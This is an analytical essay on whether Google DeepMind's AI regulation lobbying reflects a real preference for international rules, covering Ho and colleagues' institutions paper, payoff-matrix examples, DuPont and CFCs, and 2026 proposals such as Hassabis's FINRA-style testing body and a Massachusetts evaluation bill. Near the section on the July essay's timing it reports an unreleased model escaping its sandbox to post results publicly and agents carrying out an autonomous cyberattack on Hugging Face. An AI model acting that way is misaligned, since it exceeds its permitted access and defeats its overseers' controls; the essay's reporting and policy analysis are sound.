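*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) is the fullest statement of this position. It compares four institutions that could help govern the most capable AI systems. Three of the eleven authors, including Ho, worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from OpenAI and several universities, so the paper reflects the views of some DeepMind researchers rather than a decision by Google.

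Ho and colleagues begin their case for international action by noting that people can use AI products across borders. A country could regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer a cyberattack that someone planned with a foreign model. Governments may also regulate too little because they fear falling behind. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness, and expect this pressure to grow.

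| Proposed institution | What it would do | Existing examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess opportunities and risks, and build agreement among experts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
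| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety work | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from AI companies |

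Only the Governance Organization would make anything like a binding rule, and it would depend on national law to do so. ICAO, for example, sets standards for civil aviation. Governments write these into law and enforce them, and ICAO checks whether they do so properly. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse to import AI from places the organization had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. They also discuss more intrusive monitoring, such as inspections of large data centres, but expect it to be harder for governments to agree on.

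The paper therefore supports both kinds of rule. Ho and colleagues write that governments will need domestic rules on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, and their Governance Organization is meant partly to help national regulators work out those rules. They come closest to the third premise when they warn that inconsistent national rules could slow the development and spread of AI. They propose harmonizing the rules, which would be difficult without national rules in place.

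They also acknowledge that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that AI was advancing quickly even in 2023, so they suggest that smaller groups of countries might have to deal with urgent risks first. A company that took this seriously would have a reason to want some rules in place while international negotiations continued.

Hassabis has made similar proposals in public. In October 2023 he told The Guardian the world should start with a body like the IPCC. He hoped a CERN equivalent for AI safety research would follow, and perhaps one day an IAEA equivalent to audit AI systems. In early 2025 he again called for an international AGI research collaboration modelled on CERN, and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects.

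A laboratory like CERN would pool research without necessarily restricting anyone. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and an AI version might inspect Google's data centres. Hassabis's support for an inspectorate is therefore more informative than his support for a laboratory. But nobody was about to create an inspectorate, so he could support it without giving anything up.

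At a closed-door lunch with heads of government during the June 2026 G7 summit in France, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). President Trump attended. Canada welcomed the idea, but the lunch produced no binding outcome.

An alliance led by one country is narrower than the bodies Hassabis had described earlier. It resembles what Ho and colleagues call a governance club, in which like-minded countries agree on rules among themselves. Ho and colleagues write that a club can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to bring in other countries later. That matters if the most worrying developers are in China. Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests were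 increasingly shaping the global rules that the AI companies wanted. Governments outside the United States might reasonably have wondered whether they would help write those rules or just adopt them.

Google's own written proposal that month, a white paper on AI governance, was narrower still because it dealt with the United States. Much of what Hassabis proposed in July also dealt with the United States, which would lead the standards body he called for (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Google could still want a treaty eventually, but the two proposals suggest that by mid-2026 it was putting more effort into a national arrangement than an international one.

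### Why a sincere company might refuse to go first

The best argument for the international explanation is about coordination. Suppose Google and one rival each care about both profit and avoiding a catastrophe, and that the invented numbers below measure everything they care about. Each company gets 6 if no rule binds either of them, and 8 if a rule binds both, because the world is safer and neither has lost ground. A company that is bound alone gets only 3, because it pays for the precautions and loses customers while its rival goes on creating much of the same danger. The unbound rival gets *x*.

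| | Rival bound | Rival not bound |
|---|---|---|
| Google bound | 8, 8 | 3, *x* |
| Google not bound | *x*, 3 | 6, 6 |

(Google's payoff comes first in each pair.)

Google would oppose a rule that bound it alone, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 3, but would support a rule that bound both, which would raise its payoff to 8. So a company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular rule.

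The difficulty of reaching the better outcome depends on *x*. If *x* is 7, a company whose rival is bound does better by accepting the same limits (8) than by staying free of them (7), so each company only needs to be confident enough that the other will go along. If the rival will be bound with probability *p*, Google can expect 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) by binding itself and 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) by staying free. Binding itself is better when *p* is above three quarters. A voluntary agreement might therefore work if the companies can make credible promises and have some means of checking on each other.

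If *x* is 9, promises are worth much less, because the example then has the same structure as the race to release models. Each company does better unbound whatever the other does (9 instead of 8, or 6 instead of 3), so both end up with 6. With a penalty of more than 1 for breaking the rule, a company will comply as long as its rival does, and with a penalty of more than 3, it will comply even if its rival does not.

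Google would therefore have more reason to want an enforceable rule when *x* is 9 than when it is 7. A company that thinks its competitors would exploit its restraint should ask for inspectors and fines, and should worry about voluntary standards.

In this example, a sincere company and one that cares only about revenue would each oppose a rule that bound it alone, but only the sincere company would support a rule that bound everyone. For the other company, being bound along with its rival might be worth 5 instead of 8, because the rule costs money and the company places no value on the added safety.

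### Who would escape a state law?

California's bills don't fit the example well. They covered any developer above their thresholds that sold its models in the state, wherever it was based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI could hardly have given up the Californian market, so the bills would have bound all the large American developers. If Google was mainly worried about those competitors, SB 1047 put Google in the cell worth 8, provided the bill made anyone safer.

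Competitors below the thresholds would have escaped California's rules, though few of them were building frontier models. The more serious case is a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, which could ignore California while selling elsewhere, or release a model for anyone to download. A Google executive could reasonably have worried about this.

But a federal law would have much the same problem. The federal government can regulate a company in Hangzhou mostly through its access to American customers, as California would have to. It also has stronger tools, since it can restrict imports, limit chip exports and negotiate with Beijing, but preempting state laws doesn't use any of them. The coordination argument therefore gives Google a reason to want a treaty, but no obvious reason to prefer a federal rule to a California one. Google's complaint about having to follow many different state laws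 is a reason to prefer a federal rule, but it concerns the cost of compliance, not rivals that the law doesn't bind.

The size of the loss from being bound alone also matters. A payoff of 3 might be about right for a law that could delay a release by months, but SB 53's disclosure duties would be a much smaller burden. If neither company being bound is worth 6 to Google, obeying SB 53 alone might be worth 5.9. A small safety benefit would make up that difference for a company that valued safety at all.

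Google's lobbying in the United States also counts against this explanation. When Google objected to SB 1047, it asked California to defer to federal efforts, not to an international body. Its 2025 response to the federal AI Action Plan did discuss international policy, but there Google asked the government to promote approaches abroad that favoured innovation, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to the risks of AI. If Google opposed state laws mainly because it wanted an international one, that response was a good opportunity to ask for it.

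### Deference and delay

A company that says "leave it to an international body" may hold any of at least three attitudes. It may defer on principle, because it thinks only an international body has the legitimacy and reach to make the rule. It would then accept an expensive rule from that body and want the body to act quickly. Other companies defer on the condition that the rule binds their main rivals. They would accept such a rule from anyone, but they favour an international body because it can reach the most rivals.

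The less flattering possibility is venue shifting, or trying to move a decision to a forum where one expects to get the result one wants. A company that wants no rule might recommend an international forum because it expects the negotiations to take years. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes how groups that lose in one institution take their cause to a friendlier one. Venue shifting isn't inherently dishonest, and advocates of regulation do it too. Wiener took up AI safety in California partly because Congress wasn't acting.

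While the international forum does nothing, these three attitudes are hard to tell apart, because each leads a company to praise international cooperation and criticise local laws. They might differ in what the company asks for in the meantime. A company that deferred on principle could ask for a state law that would lapse once an international rule took effect, and a company that deferred conditionally could ask for one that applied only when comparable countries had adopted the same duties. A company that wanted delay would have little interest in either. The press accounts of Google's letter on SB 1047 don't mention any such request.

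The attitudes are easier to tell apart once the international body starts to act. That sometimes takes decades, so a company that has been through the whole process is a useful example.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the evidence, but in newspaper advertisements the following year it promised to stop making CFCs if credible science showed that they threatened health.

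The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Most European governments did much less, so DuPont and other American producers lost sales at home while their European rivals kept theirs. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to consider a limit on total CFC production. Producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that it made no sense for the United States to go further alone. The 1978 ban had given this coordination argument some force, but the argument was also convenient for producers, because no international limit was close to agreement. The EPA's plan stalled after Ronald Reagan became president, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

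By 1986, British scientists had discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica, governments were negotiating a treaty, and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs. That September, the Alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont also supported worldwide limits. Both still opposed American rules that other countries did not share.

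The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported the protocol but did not think the science justified deeper cuts. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had also thinned over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

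Historians disagree about why. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and DuPont was well placed to develop substitutes to sell for much more. Customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a rule that covered its foreign competitors. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much more weight to scientific and technical assessments, which changed what governments and companies thought was necessary and possible.

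The timing of DuPont's March 1988 decision fits Parson's account better, because the scientific evidence had changed between Heckert's letter and the announcement, while DuPont's commercial prospects can't have changed much. Maxwell and Briscoe's account fits the early 1980s better, when DuPont lost interest in substitutes as the threat of regulation receded. The two accounts are partly compatible, because new evidence made stricter rules more likely and stricter rules made substitutes more valuable, so a company pursuing only profit would also have responded to the science.

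DuPont argued in both 1980 and 1986 that global action was needed. In 1980 the argument helped to delay American rules when there was nothing to replace them. In 1986 DuPont made it while supporting a treaty that governments were negotiating and that would reduce its sales of an existing product. A historian who had only DuPont's statements might not notice the difference. This is a reason to judge Google by what it does when an international rule is available, and to be cautious about its general support for one.

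The history of CFCs also casts doubt on the premise that national rules get in the way of international ones. American producers wanted a treaty partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them alone. If laws in California and New York have the same effect on AI companies, they could make an international agreement more likely. But a treaty on CFCs was much easier to write. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, governments could measure them in tonnes, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. Nobody knows how to measure misalignment, and Google has no safer substitute for frontier models that a treaty would help it sell.

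### What Google did when international rules were on offer

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a binding rule on frontier models above the national level. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks and report serious incidents.

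Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. Kent Walker, writing for the company, said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

This is some evidence for the international explanation. Google accepted duties from Brussels at least as demanding as those in SB 53, when it could have refused, as Meta did, or signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. However, the Act applied to Google whether or not it signed, and signing was probably the simplest way to show compliance. Google had also lobbied for a weaker Act before it became law. Its signature therefore looks a lot like what Hacker and Pierson call reluctant acquiescence, and a company that cared only about revenue might well have signed too.

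Walker's reservations are more revealing than the signature. He complained about copyright, delay and trade secrets, all of which affect Google's revenue or its position against rivals. The EU's rules have the same limited reach as California's, since they bind every developer who sells in Europe but no others. If the coordination argument explained Google's position, one would expect Walker to have complained that the Code left out developers in other countries, but he did not. He also didn't single out the provisions on loss of control as scientifically premature, so his reservations don't support the research explanation either.

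A worldwide rule came a little closer in September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the president of the European Commission and leaders of countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore asked companies to adopt safety protocols that require testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

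Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries, plus the Commission, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China were not among them, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026). This is a serious weakness because most frontier developers are in those two countries. A treaty among the 21 would still matter to companies that wanted to sell there, but it could not make OpenAI and DeepSeek follow the same rules at home.

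The institution in the leaders' call closely resembles the Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues proposed three years earlier. Google might be expected to welcome it if it shared their view, but its opinion of the proposal is unknown. Its absence from the signatories isn't evidence either way, because only political leaders could sign. A day after the Dutch government published the call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards on frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Companies in Google's position can easily endorse international standards, so Hassabis's endorsements don't distinguish Google much from its rivals.

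On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies could sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed, but not Google. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

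The declaration deals directly with misalignment and loss of control. Developers that sign it commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers would share information about serious incidents.

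None of this is binding. The declaration sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. The declaration's strongest language concerns compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so even there it leaves enforcement to national governments. Ho and colleagues describe much the same division of labour in aviation.

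The commitments were so mild that a company that wanted international rules would seem to have had little reason to refuse them. Google had signed similar voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of Google signing the Paris Call by early December was 0.8 if it mainly wanted international rules and 0.5 if its motives were mainly commercial. The probabilities of not signing are then 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely would now give the international one a probability of about 0.29.

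Google's absence from the signatories is moderate evidence against this explanation, and there are reasons to give it less weight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the text as open to new endorsements, so Google may just be late. It may also object to a clause unrelated to the choice between national and international rules. Or it may have been reluctant to sign something the US government had not, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed and also depend on that government's goodwill. Google's absence makes it harder to believe that a preference for international rules drives its policy, but doesn't show that Google opposes such rules.

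Britain made the most recent proposal. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister wanted to negotiate a worldwide agreement and presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham called the proposal the Manchester Compact. It would ask for people to remain able to intervene in advanced AI systems, for developers to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

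Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Shah and colleagues concede much the same. Under the research explanation, this ignorance is a reason to wait, but Burnham treated it as a reason to negotiate an agreement now.

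Google does not appear to have responded to the Compact in the few days since, but that is too little time for its silence to be evidence of anything, especially as there is no text for companies to sign. Even an endorsement would be hard to interpret at this stage. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump rejects the global AI rules that Britain is seeking, as Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'*. A company would therefore have good reason to endorse the Compact whether it wanted the Compact to succeed or expected Washington to block it.

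## The 2026 proposal for outside testing and Google's conduct around it

The plan Hassabis published in his essay of 14 July 2026 would eventually lead to a binding rule that could keep a model off the American market, whereas Burnham's Compact and the Paris Call ask companies for promises. Google has since had several chances to support or resist outside testing of its models, and its responses are better evidence of its motives than the essay alone.

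### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis claims that AGI is probably only a few years away and that developers are in a race that has outpaced anyone's understanding of the technology. He therefore proposes a self-regulatory body, which is an organisation that sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay for most of the new body, and the federal government would oversee it.

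The plan has five steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above its thresholds counts as a frontier model, and everyone else, including start-ups and academics, is exempt. The body updates the benchmarks as models improve.
2. It encourages developers of frontier models to publish technical details, secure their systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research.
3. Developers voluntarily submit each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release.
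4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This could apply whatever country the model came from, and whether or not its developer lets people download it.
5. If the danger grows, the body could tighten the requirements and even coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For AI agents, they could also check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Secrecy would partly address the worry that a rule on misalignment would reward the wrong method, but it would not help with a model that recognises when it is being tested.

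The fourth step is the most important and the vaguest. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. He told Axios that he wanted the body to be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*), but that date didn't cover compulsory testing.

The plan would also let a developer use a dangerous model internally for months without submitting it, because the review happens before release. DeepMind's own research makes this gap look serious. Shah and colleagues worry about AI systems speeding up AI research, which would happen inside the laboratory. A coordinated slowdown might cover models used internally, but the ordinary testing would not.

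### Support, and doubts about FINRA

The essay was popular with Google's competitors. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs its AI division, among those who endorsed the idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and usually opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent".

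Kahn and Axios do not name Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, among the essay's supporters, so it is unproven that he endorsed it. Hassabis published it under his own name, and Axios described it as a personal manifesto. But Google's white paper had suggested a body of this kind in June, a month before the essay, so the basic idea was already company policy. The compulsory test and the slowdown are harder to attribute to Google, because Walker's summary of the white paper mentions only voluntary audits.

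Altman and Dario Amodei had made their own proposals in the preceding weeks. According to Axios's comparison, they and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models and the United States to set the terms, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the start. Altman preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis's proposal would be the least strict at first, because submission would be voluntary.

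FINRA's record gives reason to doubt it as a model. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to mark high-risk firms as "restricted", it marked none, which is strikingly low. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, though it has some interest in finding fault because it advises lawyers who bring securities cases.

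These problems could easily be worse in AI. FINRA is funded by thousands of firms, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on perhaps half a dozen, and any of them could seriously reduce its budget by leaving. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board. That would help, but FINRA is still criticized even though its board has more public members than industry members.

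The comparison tends to obscure FINRA's power over firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so a firm it expels is more or less out of business. The body Hassabis proposed would have no comparable power until the fourth step. This was the main objection of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research group LawZero. According to Kahn, Bengio told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, but that there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards.

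Bengio's demand is useful for judging motives as well as for designing the body. A date, or a criterion for when the tests were good enough, would have bound Google. Without either, a company could support the plan in July and then say every year that the tests were not yet robust enough. Hassabis may have left the point open for an innocent reason, since nobody knows how long good tests will take to develop, but he could still have proposed a deadline for deciding.

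### Why he published in July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from public sale |
| By mid-May, probably | Hassabis begins briefing officials and rivals on his plan |
| 2 June | An executive order asks for voluntary testing before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls to freeze Anthropic's most capable models |
| Early July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after government testing |
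| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his essay |
| By 21 July | OpenAI describes a model that broke out of its restrictions |

The executive order was the milder of the two federal actions in June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a measure to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The order led to a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September a group of organisations asked for its release, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

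The action against Anthropic was much more alarming for a developer. Axios reports that Anthropic lost the use of its best models overnight, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating to get them back with no established procedure. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to try to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

Axios reports, however, that Hassabis had spent months quietly briefing the administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials. If "months" is accurate, he had started by about the middle of May, before either federal action, so neither can have given him the idea. Mythos is a more plausible trigger, since it alarmed officials in April and Hassabis described that year's cyber risks as "warning shots". He had also been calling for some kind of international inspectorate since 2023, and had appealed to the G7 a month earlier. The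 administration was probably more receptive after June, because it had just improvised two interventions and had more reason to want a system.

That summer's incidents with AI agents became public too late to explain the essay. A week after it appeared, Kahn described an OpenAI post about an unreleased model that had spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. It found some and used them to post its results on a public website. In the same issue, he linked to a report of the autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out. Hassabis could have heard about the incidents privately, but they better explain what happened in September.

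Google would have given up nothing by supporting the third step of Hassabis's plan. The June order already called for a similar voluntary review, and under the plan companies would submit to one by a body that they paid for and helped to run. Supporting this step would also have given Google some protection from a sudden freeze of Gemini. Only the fourth and fifth steps would have required Google to give up much.

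### The Massachusetts bill

On 24 July, ten days after the essay, the Massachusetts Senate voted for compulsory outside testing as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the testing rules as stricter than those of California, New York and Illinois. Leading developers would have to let independent reviewers assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least once every 120 days, which no other state requires. A catastrophe here means an event that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage to property.

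The details come from an amendment that Senator Rush offered the day before the vote, printed in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Ryan's account of the bill the Senate passed includes the same 120-day evaluations and separate annual audit, so the Senate very probably adopted the amendment, perhaps with changes. The table compares the amendment with the essay.

| | Hassabis's plan | Massachusetts amendment |
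|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | A national self-regulatory body, with federal agencies and laboratories | An outside evaluator that the developer hires |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding |
| When | Up to 30 days before release | At least every 120 days, plus a yearly audit of compliance |
| What it covers | Cyber, biological and other serious risks, deception, evasion of safeguards | Each type of catastrophic risk, and the ability to automate AI research |
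| Models used only inside the company | Not mentioned | Covered if much more capable than the released ones |
| Publication | No duty to publish results | A public report within 30 days, with limited redactions |
| Is it compulsory? | Not at first | Yes, from January 2027 for existing large developers |
| If the results are bad | Eventually, no release in the United States | No power to halt development |

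Each proposal is stricter in some ways. Hassabis's plan would eventually let a body keep a model off the market, which the Massachusetts proposal would not. But the Massachusetts proposal would require testing within months and make the results public. Its evaluators would also have to review the developer's own account of the risks and say whether they disagreed with it.

The evaluators in Massachusetts would be partly independent of the developer. They could not depend on the developer financially, and the developer could not tie their pay to their findings. They would certify this to the state's attorney general, who would also publish standards for their qualifications. The amendment is firmer here than the federal draft that Anthropic circulated in October, which would let evaluators certify themselves.

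Google opposed the rules, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* dates that report to 3 September and places Google and OpenAI on one side, and Anthropic and safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project on the other. By then the Senate had passed its version and the bill was in a conference committee, where members of the two chambers try to agree on a single text. The House version contained no rules on frontier models, so the text at issue was the Senate's, S.3228.

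OpenAI explained its objections, but Google does not seem to have done so publicly. OpenAI told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people, and that inconsistent state laws would cause confusion. It asked for something like the Illinois law, which requires a yearly audit of whether a developer is following its own safety rules. Its state policy chief, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

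Google may agree with all of this. The argument about confusion matches what it says in favour of preemption. The argument about delay is weaker, because nothing in the amendment's text requires a developer to wait for an evaluation before a release, although a cautious developer might wait anyway. Google could also have made a fair complaint about the drafting. A developer would update its risk report only every 180 days, but an evaluator would have to review the latest one at least every 120, so evaluators would sometimes review the same report twice. Changing one of those numbers would fix the problem, so it isn't a reason to oppose the bill.

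The bill required much of what Hassabis had asked for in July, which is awkward for Google. He wanted third-party auditors and tests for dangerous capabilities, and wrote that urgent action was needed. Even if he wanted a national system and a state rule would get in its way, a clause ending the state's rule once a federal one took effect would have dealt with the conflict. No national system existed in early September, and the reports do not mention Google asking for such a clause.

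Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill has been in conference since 30 July and that the two chambers must agree on a text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. In early December the House's chief negotiator said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while the Senate's was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them. There is no sign that Google's opposition has held the bill up. The package also contains a contentious change to a tax rebate that voters had approved, and bills this large often stall anyway.

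### The standards body loses its supervisor

Hassabis's proposal initially gained support in Washington. By 21 July the administration was considering a body of this kind under the SEC, with support from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body and supervise it, so it is a less odd choice for AI than it seems.

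The plan had shrunk by 24 September, when The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up a body themselves, without government oversight, and launch it by early 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's summary of the report, the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

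If the report is right, the administration turned down government supervision, so the companies did not obviously choose to escape it. Still, losing the government changes the plan more than the shared reference to FINRA suggests. A private body cannot keep an American developer's model off the market or require a Chinese developer to take a test. It would also probably struggle to coordinate a slowdown, because rivals that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. That leaves roughly the second and third of Hassabis's five steps.

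Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill and also joined the Standards Authority, so a company can evidently want both. Google's participation in the Authority is therefore suspicious only in combination with its opposition to the bill.

Five days after The Information's report, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to a set of voluntary promises at the White House. President Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), but Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

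The companies promised to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside audits and a committee of independent board members to review progress. The agreement included no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

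Reactions to the commitment depended on what people wanted from it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it left companies free to define the scope of their own oversight, and both descriptions seem accurate.

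The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House published a schedule on one of its X accounts. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the terms:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
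- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

Each company writes its own January standards, which are internal and separate from any the Standards Authority may produce. The schedule also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so an auditor hired on 31 December could report as late as 2029 without anyone breaking a commitment.

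The schedule is still useful because the public can see whether a company misses a date it has announced, which was not possible with the September accord. It also shows that Google will accept voluntary outside audits, which it agreed to less than four weeks after a report that it opposed compulsory outside evaluation in Massachusetts. Under both arrangements, Google hires and pays the outside evaluator. The differences are that Massachusetts would define what the evaluator must examine, publish the results and make refusal illegal.

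### Self-regulation that forestalls law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett present a theory of why companies restrain themselves when a law is on the way. In their model, a company first decides how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend the money and effort needed to organise and demand a law. If the public does, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be.

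Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 4. Campaigning would leave the public with a net gain of 6. If a company voluntarily provides protection worth slightly more than 6, the public has no reason to campaign, and the company avoids a law that would have required protection worth 10. If campaigning cost 8, protection worth slightly more than 2 would be enough, so a company can offer less when a law is harder to pass.

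In the example, the public is no worse off, since it ends up with a little over 6 either way and does not have to campaign. Maxwell and his colleagues also found conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves everyone better off. They found that companies cut toxic emissions faster in American states where conservation groups had more members, and they used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. This fits the theory, although states with many conservationists may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution.

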